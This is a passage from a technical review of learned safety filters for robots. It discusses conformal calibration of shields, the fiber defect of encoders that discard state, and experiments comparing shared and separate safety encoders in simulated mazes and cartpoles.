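If a new spill and the 50 recorded ones are exchangeable, the new spill's $p_{\max}$ is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Exchangeability holds, for example, if all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The shield accepts the new spill only if it takes one of the lowest six places, which happens with a probability of at most 6/51, or 11.8%. This bound holds even if the classifier is inaccurate.

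As Mootz and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so it can fail for a particular set. With only 50 spills, a given threshold could easily have a true miss rate of 7% or 16%. Stricter targets also require more failures. Fifty spills cannot support a target below about 2%, and a 1% target requires at least 99.

Calibration gave a threshold of 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Kim and colleagues then ran each shield 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

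| Information available | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pouring motion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each shield let through 7 spills in 50 trials, about as many as expected from the 12% target. But when the bottle was empty, so pouring was harmless, the colour-only shield allowed pouring in 9 trials and the shield with touch allowed it in 30.

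The colour-only shield was almost as likely to allow pouring with a full bottle as with an empty one. A shield that ignored the camera and allowed 12% of pours at random would also meet the target, and it would allow nearly as many pours with the empty bottle. Calibration therefore controls how many dangers the shield misses, but it cannot help the shield tell dangerous pours from safe ones. When the observation reveals less about the danger, the shield has to block more harmless actions to meet the same target.

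It also depends on a backup action that is safe regardless of the missing information. Holding the bottle still prevents a spill whether or not it contains rice, but holding the wax pan still is the wrong response. Calibrating the colour-only wax filter would therefore not have saved the wax.

### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

Another way to deal with a hidden factor is to prepare for several possible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the example of a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate. The egg may land correctly or flip over, depending on its weight and the amount of oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot can observe.

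Their method starts from the world model's predicted distribution over the next summary. It adds nearby alternatives, excludes those that look unlike anything in the training data, and uses conformal calibration to set how far the alternatives may be from the original prediction. The robot then chooses the action with the best result under the worst remaining alternative. On a real robot arm, the resulting safety filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

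Like a shield based on the belief support, such a filter would block the agent from tilting even an empty bottle as long as a spill remained plausible.

A filter can also become more cautious when its model's predictions turn out to be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares the summary that the model predicted with the one it infers from the next observation, and uses the error to adjust how much the filter relies on the model's predictions. This helps only if the hidden factor has visible effects before the failure, and an opaque bottle can look exactly as predicted until the first grains fall.

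### What changes when the agent explores

The wax and rice filters guard fixed policies. One policy holds a pan still, and the other had finished learning to tilt a bottle. Kim and colleagues trained the filters on prerecorded data and did not test whether an agent could use them to learn a new task safely. Any implications for an exploring agent are therefore inferred from their results and related work.

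Exchangeability is the main obstacle. An agent changes its behaviour as it learns, so its later mistakes may not resemble those used for calibration. If the 50 recorded spills all came from slow tilts, they are little help in judging how well the model predicts spills from fast tilts. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and leave extending the guarantee to actions proposed by a planner for future work.

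An agent trained with a shield may also learn to take dangerous actions that the shield misses. The shield blocks the dangerous actions it detects, but those to which the model wrongly gives a low probability of failure can still earn reward, so training favours them. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a similar bias in choosing among new policies. Picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is too low.

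One approach starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how far the new policy may depart from it. If the limit is 5 and the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time, the new policy may take it at most about 5% of the time. Conformal calibration on the safe policy's data sets the limit so that the expected rate of violations stays below a chosen level. The new policy may not take any action that the safe policy never takes, however useful that action might be. Tests of this approach covered medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, among other tasks, but not robots with cameras.

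Another option is to recalibrate after every policy change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car among pedestrians who react to how it drives, so each new driving policy makes the old calibration data unrepresentative. The car collects new data in every episode and widens its safety margin according to how much the next policy will differ from the current one. This requires a safe initial policy and a known limit on how strongly the pedestrians' movements can change in response to the car's.

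Recalibrating the rice robot's shield after each policy update would require 50 new spills, which would defeat the shield's purpose outside a simulator. Spills would also add up during training, because a correctly calibrated target of 12% still allows about 12 for every 100 dangerous pours the agent proposes.

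## Can a safety check work if the encoder discards part of the state?

An encoder reduces each observation to a short vector, so it can lose information that the sensors captured. The wax and rice experiments left Kim and colleagues with the question of when a learned representation is sufficient for reliable control. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) answers a version of this question for safety. It shows that an encoder can often discard part of the state without much harm, but that there is one kind of loss no check on the embedding can make up for.

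### Fibers and certificates

The analysis treats the encoder $E$ as a function of the physical state $x$, so the embedding is $z = E(x)$. The fiber of an embedding is the set of states that share it. If we count the camera as part of $E$, aliased states always lie in the same fiber, and the rest of the encoder may add further states to it. Only reachable states matter, meaning those the system can get to from its starting conditions under its policy.

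Safety is now a number, $h(x)$, which is negative during a violation and otherwise zero or more. For a cart on a track that extends 2 metres either side of the centre, Mootz and colleagues use $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position. This is 1 in the middle and 0 at the ends. A certificate is a function $\phi$ of the embedding that never overstates true safety:

$$\phi(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x.$$

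If a certificate is zero or more, the system is safe. The certificate has only one value for each fiber, the set of states that share an embedding, so it can be no higher than the lowest $h$ in that fiber. If the encoder gives the same embedding to a cart in the middle, where $h = 1$, and a cart at 1.5 metres, where $h = 0.25$, the certificate can be at most 0.25 for both.

An encoder can merge equally safe states without weakening a safety check. The contrastive loss of Doan and colleagues relies on this when it lets the safe states of the lava grid share an embedding. The check can fail when a fiber, the set of states that map to the same embedding, contains states that differ in safety. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already dealt with such fibers by counting an embedding as safe only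 if no unsafe state maps to it, so a single unsafe state rules out its whole fiber. Mootz and colleagues also measure how far safety falls within the fiber.

### A failure that leaves no trace

Their main example has two variables. With a dot for the rate of change and $u$ for the action, they change according to

$$\dot{x}_1 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = b\,x_1 - a\,x_2,$$

and true safety is $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$. The encoder keeps only $x_1$. If $a$ is negative, $x_2$ grows on its own.

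Take $a = -1$, $b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, with a policy that always chooses $u = 0$. Two runs start at $x_1 = 0$. In one, $x_2$ starts at 0, nothing ever changes, and $h$ stays at 1. In the other, $x_2$ starts at 0.01 and grows as $0.01e^t$, so

$$h = 1 - 0.005\,e^t.$$

This falls below zero after 5.3 seconds and reaches about −109 after 10 seconds. The embedding and the action are 0 throughout both runs.

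A monitor that receives only embeddings and actions therefore has the same input in both runs and must give the same output. Memory does not help, because the two histories are identical. Comparing the world model's predictions with what happens next does not help either, because the model $\dot{z} = u$ is exactly right in both runs. A filter like the one in *When World Models Lie*, which becomes more cautious after prediction errors, would have no error to react to. No certificate can exist, since its value at $z = 0$ would have to be lower than every number that $h$ reaches.

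The function $\phi(z) = 1 - z$ nevertheless passes the usual test for a barrier function, which checks how the function's value changes under the model. It stays at 1 in both runs and overstates true safety by $0.5x_2$. This does not contradict Lutkus and colleagues' guarantee, which requires some embeddings to which no unsafe state maps, because here every embedding has an unsafe state that maps to it.

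Changing the policy would not reveal the danger. Any policy that chooses actions from the embeddings gives both runs the same actions, so the gap between their $x_2$ values still doubles about every 0.7 seconds. If large positive and large negative values of $x_2$ were both dangerous, no such policy could keep both runs safe for long. A controller that could measure $x_2$ could keep both safe by steering $x_1$ to pull $x_2$ back, so such policies would fail because the embedding lacks the information needed to control $x_2$.

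*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) turns similar reasoning into an audit. It compares the best result that any rule could achieve from a given input with the best result from the full state, rather than testing one monitor. A better monitor with the same input cannot close a gap between the two, but a different representation might.

### What it takes to rule out a certificate

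The example combines three properties:

- The discarded variable is hidden, meaning that it never affects the embedding, even later.
- It is unstable, so small differences grow.
- Safety falls without limit along the reachable part of the fiber.

Mootz and colleagues show that a certificate can exist once the last property is removed. They replace $\ell x_2$ with $\ell\tanh(x_2)$, which levels off at $\ell$ as $x_2$ grows. With $\ell = 0.5$, the function $\phi(z) = 0.5 - z$ never overstates safety. Keeping $x_1$ at or below 0.5 is then enough to stay safe, even though $x_2$ is still hidden and unstable. The certificate is conservative, since at $x_1 = 0$ its value is 0.5, while true safety may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

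If the discarded variable is not completely hidden, memory becomes useful. Suppose $x_2$ has a small effect on the embedding, so that $\dot{x}_1 = u + c\,x_2$. The agent can then work out the missing variable from how the embedding changes:

$$x_2 = \frac{\dot{z} - u}{c}.$$

When $c$ is 0.01, however, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate of change causes an error of 1 in the estimate of $x_2$. Mootz and colleagues do not establish how much history an agent would need, or how much noise it could tolerate, as the effect on the embedding weakens.

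### A lower limit on true safety

When safety varies only so much within each fiber, a check on the embedding still limits how bad things can get. To measure the variation, choose one reachable reference state $x_z$ in each fiber. The fiber defect is the largest drop in safety from this reference to any other reachable state $x$ in the same fiber:

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big(h(x_z) - h(x)\big).$$

States that are safer than the reference do not increase it.

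The other source of error is the world model. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between the true rate of change of the embedding and the rate the model predicts, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\phi$. The designer chooses a constant $\alpha$, and the policy must keep the model's predicted rate of fall in $\phi$ at or below $\alpha\phi$. With a perfect model, $\phi$ could never cross zero from above, because the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as $\phi$ does. Model error can increase the actual rate of fall by as much as $L\gamma$, so $\phi$ may fall as far as $-L\gamma/\alpha$. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 4$, this limit is −0.1. Lutkus and colleagues had already derived this margin for model error.

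Mootz and colleagues add the fiber defect. If $\phi$ does not exceed true safety at the reference states, and $\phi$ starts at or above $-L\gamma/\alpha$, then at every later time

$$h(x) \ge \phi(z) - D(z) \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar{D}\right),$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. In the impossible example, $\gamma$ is 0 but $\bar{D}$ is infinite.

The lower limit on the right is zero at best and usually negative, so by itself it allows some violation. To rule out violations, the designer can subtract both margins from $\phi$ and have the policy enforce this stricter rule. This shrinks the area where the agent may operate, and the designer has to check again that the policy can satisfy the rule.

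Model error alone can be too large for a proof of safety. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety check on a simulated quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. The check evaluates the worst case over all the states that measurement error allows. All five flights passed without a collision, compared with one of five when the check used only the estimated state. But the measured model error made the formal margins negative, so the evidence for safety comes from the flights, not a proof. Better sensors would shrink the set of states this check covers, but they would not shrink a fiber, which changes only if the encoder does.

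### Why hidden dynamics that die out are less dangerous

Suppose two states have the same embedding, so the policy treats them alike. If the hidden dynamics contract, any difference between the states keeps shrinking. The visible part of the system can still push the hidden variable away from zero, but the contraction pulls it back more strongly the farther it goes. If the push is limited, the variable stops where the two balance, so it stays within a finite range. If safety also changes at a limited rate across states with the same embedding, it can fall only by a finite amount.

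The two-variable system shows how the margin depends on the decay speed. Mootz and colleagues hold $x_1$ at 0.5 and let $x_2$ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. They use $\phi(z) = 1 - z$, which stays at 0.5, and take $x_2 = 0$ as the reference. For positive $a$, $x_2$ tends towards $0.5/a$. The table applies their formula to several values of $a$.

| Decay rate $a$ | $x_2$ tends towards | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Fiber defect | Lower limit on $h$ |
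|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 | −2.00 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | infinite | none |

A finite defect can therefore be large. With a decay rate of 0.1, the bound is valid but permits a serious violation.

For a general system, Mootz and colleagues prove that the size of the hidden part never exceeds $V_0 + \kappa/a$, where $V_0$ bounds its initial size and $\kappa$ bounds the push on it. This bounds the defect without a search through every fiber, but the bound can be loose. When $a = 0.8$, the bound on the defect is 1.43, while the true value is 0.40.

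For linear systems, no continuous certificate exists if some hidden direction grows and affects safety. If no hidden direction does both, the fiber defect is finite. A designer can check which case applies from the encoder, the dynamics and the safety function before training a policy. The result assumes that the visible part of the system stays bounded, and it does not cover hidden directions that neither grow nor decay.

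### Would training discard such a variable?

Common training methods do not prevent an encoder from discarding part of the state. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study encoders trained with two losses. One makes the next embedding predictable from the current embedding and the action. The other keeps the embeddings spread out, so the encoder cannot give every observation the same embedding. Toso and colleagues prove that, for some linear systems, both losses can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable variable. This can happen when the stable variables evolve independently of the unstable ones, because an encoder that keeps only the stable variables can still produce embeddings that are perfectly predictable and spread out as required.

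To fix this, they train a second network to recover the actions from the embeddings at the start and end of a short run. In the two-variable example, $x_1$ shows only the sum of two successive actions. The order of the actions affects $x_2$, so the encoder must keep $x_2$ for the network to recover both actions.

Toso and colleagues tested the new loss on a cartpole, a cart that must balance a pole. A simple feedback controller based on the learned dynamics failed in all ten trials with the standard losses and succeeded in all ten with the new one. Two planners that search through simulated actions succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the standard losses, so those encoders had not completely lost the pole's motion. The new loss protects only information about what the agent's actions can influence, so it does not directly train the encoder to represent an obstacle that the agent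 cannot move.

### A cart that drifts off its track

Mootz and colleagues also use a simulated cartpole, but for them the danger is the end of the track. They first consider an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it turns. Without friction, the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is and whatever its constant speed. The embedding is therefore enough to predict the pole's motion perfectly, but it contains no information about where the cart is.

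Two runs started with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart stood still in the middle of the track. In the other, it was 1.5 metres from the middle and moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The embeddings and actions were identical in both runs, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Steady drift is enough to make safety fall without limit, even though the cart's position does not grow exponentially here.

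Mootz and colleagues then trained two variants of an encoder that reduces the four state variables to two numbers. The plain variant learns to make the embedding's motion predictable and to imitate an expert controller that receives the full state. The other variant adds a loss that penalises errors in a linear prediction of the cart's position from the embedding. They trained each variant 30 times, with matching random seeds.

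To test whether the bound was usable, they built a barrier $\phi$ from the position readout and lowered it until it did not overstate safety at any recorded state. They counted the bound as usable if the highest value of $\phi$ exceeded the sum of the two margins, because the bound would then guarantee safety on some stretch of track if the estimates were correct. One plain encoder let the cart leave the track and is missing from the last three rows of the table.

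| Measure | Plain | With position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average imitation error | 1.00 N² | 1.00 N² |
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated variation within a fiber | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The results differ so sharply because the typical margins add up to about 1.0 for a plain encoder but about 0.38 with the position loss. Since $\phi$ can never exceed 1, no state can pass the check with the plain encoder. With the position loss, states can pass only within 1.25 metres of the centre, at most.

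Model error would have been a poor guide to choosing an encoder, because it was somewhat higher on average for the encoders with the usable bound, and its ranges for the two variants overlapped. The ranges of estimated variation within fibers did not overlap. For many plain encoders, the recorded data contained pairs of states with almost the same embedding, even though the cart was near the centre in one state and about 1.5 metres away in the other.

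The drop in variation follows partly from the experiment's design, since safety depends only on the cart's position and the additional position loss trains the encoder to preserve it. The more informative findings are that adding this loss did not make imitation worse and that model error did not reveal the difference between the encoders. The number of usable bounds also depends on $\alpha$, which was 4 in the table. With $\alpha$ at 1, 3 of the 30 encoders trained with the position loss had a usable bound, and with $\alpha$ at 8 all 30 did. No plain encoder had one at any of the four settings tested.

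The count may underrate the plain encoders, because lowering $\phi$ to fit the recorded states already accounts for some of the variation within fibers, and Mootz and colleagues then subtract the full estimate of that variation. The split also doesn't reflect a difference in behaviour, since 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in the tests. In one run with the other encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier was still at 0.26.

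### From a cartpole to a camera

None of these numbers is enough to certify an encoder. Mootz and colleagues estimated the variation by comparing recorded states with nearly equal embeddings and by searching along part of each fiber, then used the larger result. The comparison uses only states that the system visited, but the paired states come from neighbouring fibers rather than the same one. The search can miss parts of a fiber and include states that the system never reaches. Either estimate may therefore be too low or too high. Mootz and colleagues also did not build a filter that enforces the stricter barrier.

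Their encoders had a much easier task than encoding camera images, because they received the true state as input and their training data included its exact rates of change and the actions of an expert with full information. The theory covers encoders that depend on the current state alone, so it does not yet apply to the recurrent encoders in Safe SLAC or SafeDreamer.

A robot that learns from images usually has no record of the true state, which is needed to calculate the fiber defect. In their work on the conservatism of safety filters, Mootz and colleagues therefore replace the fiber defect with the overlap, which needs only recorded transitions labelled safe or unsafe.

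## Should the safety check have its own encoder?

An agent that plans with a world model already has an encoder. Its safety check can use that encoder's embedding or have its own encoder. Mootz and colleagues compare these options by setting every safety check to accept about the same share of dangerous actions, then counting how many safe actions each one refuses. Each of these false alarms restricts where the agent can explore.

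### Three places to use the safety labels

The comparison covers three designs from earlier work, which differ in what the safety labels train:

1. The world model learns without the labels and then stays unchanged. Only a classifier, which judges actions from the world model's embedding, learns from them. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) also builds its filter on a fixed world model.
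2. The labels help to train the world model. An extra network predicts the label from the embedding and the action, and its errors change the encoder. SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, follows this design with its cost loss.
3. The world model stays unchanged, and a second encoder learns from the labels. The planner uses the first embedding and the filter uses the second. Mootz and colleagues place the network of Mani and colleagues, which predicts the number of steps to a violation, in this group.

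The encoder of Doan and colleagues is closest to the third design, because its only task during exploration is to recognise danger.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

If a safe state and a dangerous one share an embedding, a filter has to treat them alike. Recorded camera data almost never contain an exact match, so Mootz and colleagues group similar embeddings and similar actions into cells. They call a transition a hazard if the action causes a violation or leaves the agent in a state from which the backup policy cannot avoid one. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards,

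$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose the data fill three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of B and C to avoid accepting a hazard, so it also refuses those 50 safe transitions. It can accept all of A, so 50 is the fewest safe transitions it can refuse. The same argument proves the general result, because such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, and the overlap is the fraction of safe transitions in those cells.

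The standard is so strict that a single hazard in cell B raises the overlap from 0.2 to 0.5. If the designer tolerates one missed hazard in ten, the filter can accept B and reject only 20 safe transitions.

The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 1 if all transitions share one cell and 0 if each has its own, so it can rank encoders only at the same resolution. It is still more useful here than the fiber defect. With yes-or-no labels, the defect reaches its maximum of 1 if even one fiber contains both a safe state and an unsafe one, so nearly every encoder would get the same score.

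### A block that only the camera shows

Mootz and colleagues tested the designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action is labelled a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. This label includes cases where braking comes too late, which a one-step label would miss.

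The encoders receive two successive images of 64 by 64 pixels, along with the ball's position and velocity. The walls never move, so position and velocity are enough to predict a collision with them. The block is in a different place in each episode, and only the images show where it is.

The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the transitions were hazards. To calculate the overlap, Mootz and colleagues divided each embedding into 100 clusters and the actions into nine groups, which gives 900 cells. With 96,000 training transitions, the average cell contains about 107 transitions, 18 of them hazards. An encoder has to separate hazards from safe transitions well for many cells to contain no hazards.

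They then trained the same small classifier on each embedding and used conformal calibration to set its threshold so that it would accept at most 2% of new hazards. They used one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes, because hazards from the same episode would be too similar.

| Measure | Unchanged world model | Labels added to world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
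| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The filters refuse far fewer safe actions than you would expect from the overlap because they may miss a few hazards and can distinguish transitions in the same cell. The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap at both 50 and 200 clusters.

All the overlap figures come from training transitions, so the separate encoder's low overlap could partly reflect memorised labels. A test on new data suggests that memorisation is not the main reason. A filter that refused exactly the cells with a training hazard refused 42% to 44% of the new safe transitions and accepted 1.1% to 1.3% of the new hazards.

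The last row of the table covers hazards that would have been harmless without the block. The first filter accepted 15.3% of these while meeting its 2% target almost exactly. Both rates are possible only if block hazards made up at most about 12% of all hazards. A filter can therefore miss a rare kind of danger quite often and still meet its target. A designer especially concerned about obstacles could calibrate the filter only on collisions with obstacles, but a filter that cannot detect the block would then reject many more safe actions.

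### Pairs of scenes

Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes to test directly whether each encoder preserved the block's position. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball position, ball velocity and action proposed by the planner. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Measure | Unchanged world model | Labels added to world model | Separate encoder |
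|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Pairs the filter told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Relative distance within a pair | 0.000012 | 0.011 | 0.88 |

The last row gives the typical distance between the two embeddings of a pair, divided by the typical distance between the embeddings of hazard scenes from different pairs. In the unchanged world model, moving the block hardly affected the embedding. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, causing one false alarm per pair. It accepted the action in both scenes of the other 116, letting through one hazard per pair. The images of the two states differ, so the states are not aliased, but the encoder discarded the difference.

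The world model of Toso and colleagues probably lost information about the block because its training did little to preserve it. The action-recovery loss does not directly protect information about a block that the ball cannot move, and predicting the next embedding requires the block's position only on the small share of transitions where the ball hits it.

Adding the safety labels increased the relative distance about 900-fold, but only to 1% of the distance between unrelated scenes, so the labels affected the encoder too weakly to help much. The label loss had a weight of one, and Mootz and colleagues do not report results for a higher weight. Most of the labels also depended only on the walls, so the encoder could predict them well without the block.

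### Letting the planner drive

In the last experiment, the planner chose the actions and each filter decided whether to carry them out or brake. The first two columns of results cover only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal, while the contact rates cover all 150. An episode counts as stopped if the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything within 60 actions.

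| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Unchanged world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to world model | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the filter stopped it in most episodes that would otherwise have ended in a collision. The other two filters stopped the ball in most episodes.

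The separate encoder had the most wall contacts, 9 in 150 episodes, compared with one or two for one of the other encoders and none for the other. This is perhaps partly because its ball kept moving and so met more walls. The calibration probably contributed too. All three filters have the same overall limit on misses, but they reach it with different kinds of mistakes. If block hazards are 10% of all hazards, the first filter's misses are nearly all block hazards, and it accepts only about 0.3% of wall hazards. The separate encoder's filter would spread its misses more evenly and accept about 2% of wall hazards.

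The 2% limit also doesn't strictly apply in this experiment. The calibration data contained random pushes, which could partly cancel each other, while the planner held one push for all five steps. The hazards it proposed may therefore have differed from those used to set the threshold.

### How much did the separate encoder contribute?

The comparison favours a separate encoder, but several things differed besides the use of the labels. The world model's encoder was a transformer with a 192-number embedding, while the separate encoder was a convolutional network with a 20-number embedding that included the ball's position and velocity as four of its numbers. The separate encoder also learned to predict a braking time, a graded target that the other designs lacked. Mootz and colleagues trained it three times with different random seeds but trained each of the other two encoders only once.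 Training the transformer on safety labels alone would help show how much of the improvement came from separating the tasks.

The number of refusals is also an imperfect measure of what information an encoder has kept. Mootz and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on the full state, which includes the block's exact position, and another on only the ball's position and velocity. The table shows the share of safe actions that each filter refused at different limits on accepted hazards.

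| Limit on accepted hazards | Position and velocity | Full state | Unchanged world model | Labels added | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

At the 2% limit, the full-state filter refused more safe actions than the one with the separate encoder, even though the full state contained everything it needed. The separate encoder had already turned the images into features from which a small classifier could easily predict danger. The unchanged world model also did much better than position and velocity alone, though neither input included the block's position. Some of the separate encoder's lead therefore comes from the form of its embedding. The scene pairs are better evidence that it preserved information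 the other two had lost.

The lead disappears at the 20% limit. If block hazards are at most 12% of all hazards, a filter could miss every one and still stay within the limit, so knowing the block's position no longer helps it much.

All of these results come from one simulated maze and one world model, which is not trained to reconstruct images. SafeDreamer's world model is, and Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss greatly affected how far their agent could reduce costs. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image would be more likely to represent the block. Adding a safety signal to a shared encoder also worked in Mootz and colleagues' cartpole experiment, but their position loss trained the encoder to predict a precise number at every step.

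### What a shared encoder makes possible

The simplest reason to share an encoder is that only one has to be trained. A separate encoder has to learn how to interpret images from safety labels, which are scarce when collecting examples of hazards could damage a real machine. An encoder shared with a world model can also learn from recorded steps that have no safety label.

A shared embedding also lets the planner predict danger, as in SafeDreamer. The maze experiment did not test this advantage, because the planner used the original world model in all three designs, even when the filter used the jointly trained embedding.

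Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, measured how much such predictions help. They kept a world model unchanged and trained small classifiers to rank 17 possible plans from the same starting image by risk. One classifier received the current embedding and the planned actions, and another received the world model's predicted embeddings for the following steps. With the current embedding and the actions, the classifier ranked a dangerous plan as riskier than a safe one with probability 0.547 in a task with two rooms and 0.527 for a robot arm, where guessing would give 0.5. With the predicted embeddings, the probability was 0.791 in both.

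Like the first classifier, a separate encoder without a world model has to learn from data where a long sequence of actions will lead. It may do better with more data, though. Deng and colleagues trained on plans from only 128 states per task, whereas the maze encoder learned from 96,000 transitions and judged short actions.

Memory is another reason to share an encoder. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a filter that relies on a world model's recurrent summary cannot run without that model. A separate encoder would need its own memory of earlier observations.

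A general-purpose embedding may also be easier to reuse when the situations to avoid change. While the robot is in use, *AnySafe* lets a user give the filter an image of a new situation to avoid. An encoder trained to recognise collisions may have discarded the details needed to recognise that situation. But a shared encoder has the same problem if its training did not require it to keep those details, as happened with the block.

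### Prediction and danger can need different features

Sharing the world model's encoder is risky when the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* describes how the model's errors can spread to a safety value learned from simulated runs. If the model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, the filter becomes overconfident and intervenes too late. A separate encoder trained on recorded outcomes avoids this source of error but can make its own mistakes.

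Tabbara and colleagues found that an encoder can be good for judging danger but poor for prediction. They used encoders pre-trained on large image collections and tested two kinds of filter. One judges a proposed action directly, while the other first uses a world model to predict the next embedding. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. Without a filter, there were 4.98 violations per episode. With the unchanged R3M encoder, there were 1.88 with the direct filter and 8.14 with the predictive one. With another encoder, DINO, the direct filter did worse than the predictive one, with 3.52 violations compared with 1.86.

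They then let the safety training change the encoders. This reduced violations in 16 of the 18 combinations of six encoders and three tasks. It also made the existing world models unusable, because they had learned to predict the old embeddings. An agent that keeps its world model therefore needs the old encoder for planning and the new one for safety. The new encoders with a direct filter had fewer violations than the old ones with a predictive filter in 13 of 18 comparisons.

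However, the safer filters were often more cautious. In a task where a car had to reach a goal among hazards, success fell for five of the six encoders, including a drop from 86% to 32% with R3M. Tabbara and colleagues did not adjust the filters to miss dangers at the same rate, so some of the reduction in violations may simply reflect stricter decisions. The calibration in the maze study avoids this ambiguity.

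### Using the shared model only for movement

A filter can also take its predictions from the world model and its information about obstacles from another source. Deng and colleagues tried this in mazes not used in training. The world model predicts where the agent will be after each part of its plan. Another network turns the current image into a risk map, and the filter checks a small window of this map around each predicted position. If part of the plan looks risky, the agent searches for a similar plan that passes the check.

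Agents reached the goal without a violation in 50 of 64 tasks with this method, compared with 34 when the filter estimated risk from the world model's embedding alone. Violations fell from 30 tasks to 2. Attention over separate image patches, without the map, did no better than the embedding alone. The map worked best because it directly matched each predicted position with the obstacles around it. This matching is easy in a maze seen from above, but a robot arm or a camera at eye level has no such simple map.

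A second encoder can recover only information that is in the observations and that the first encoder dropped. It could not have determined from Kim and colleagues' colour images whether the opaque bottle was full, because the images did not contain that information.
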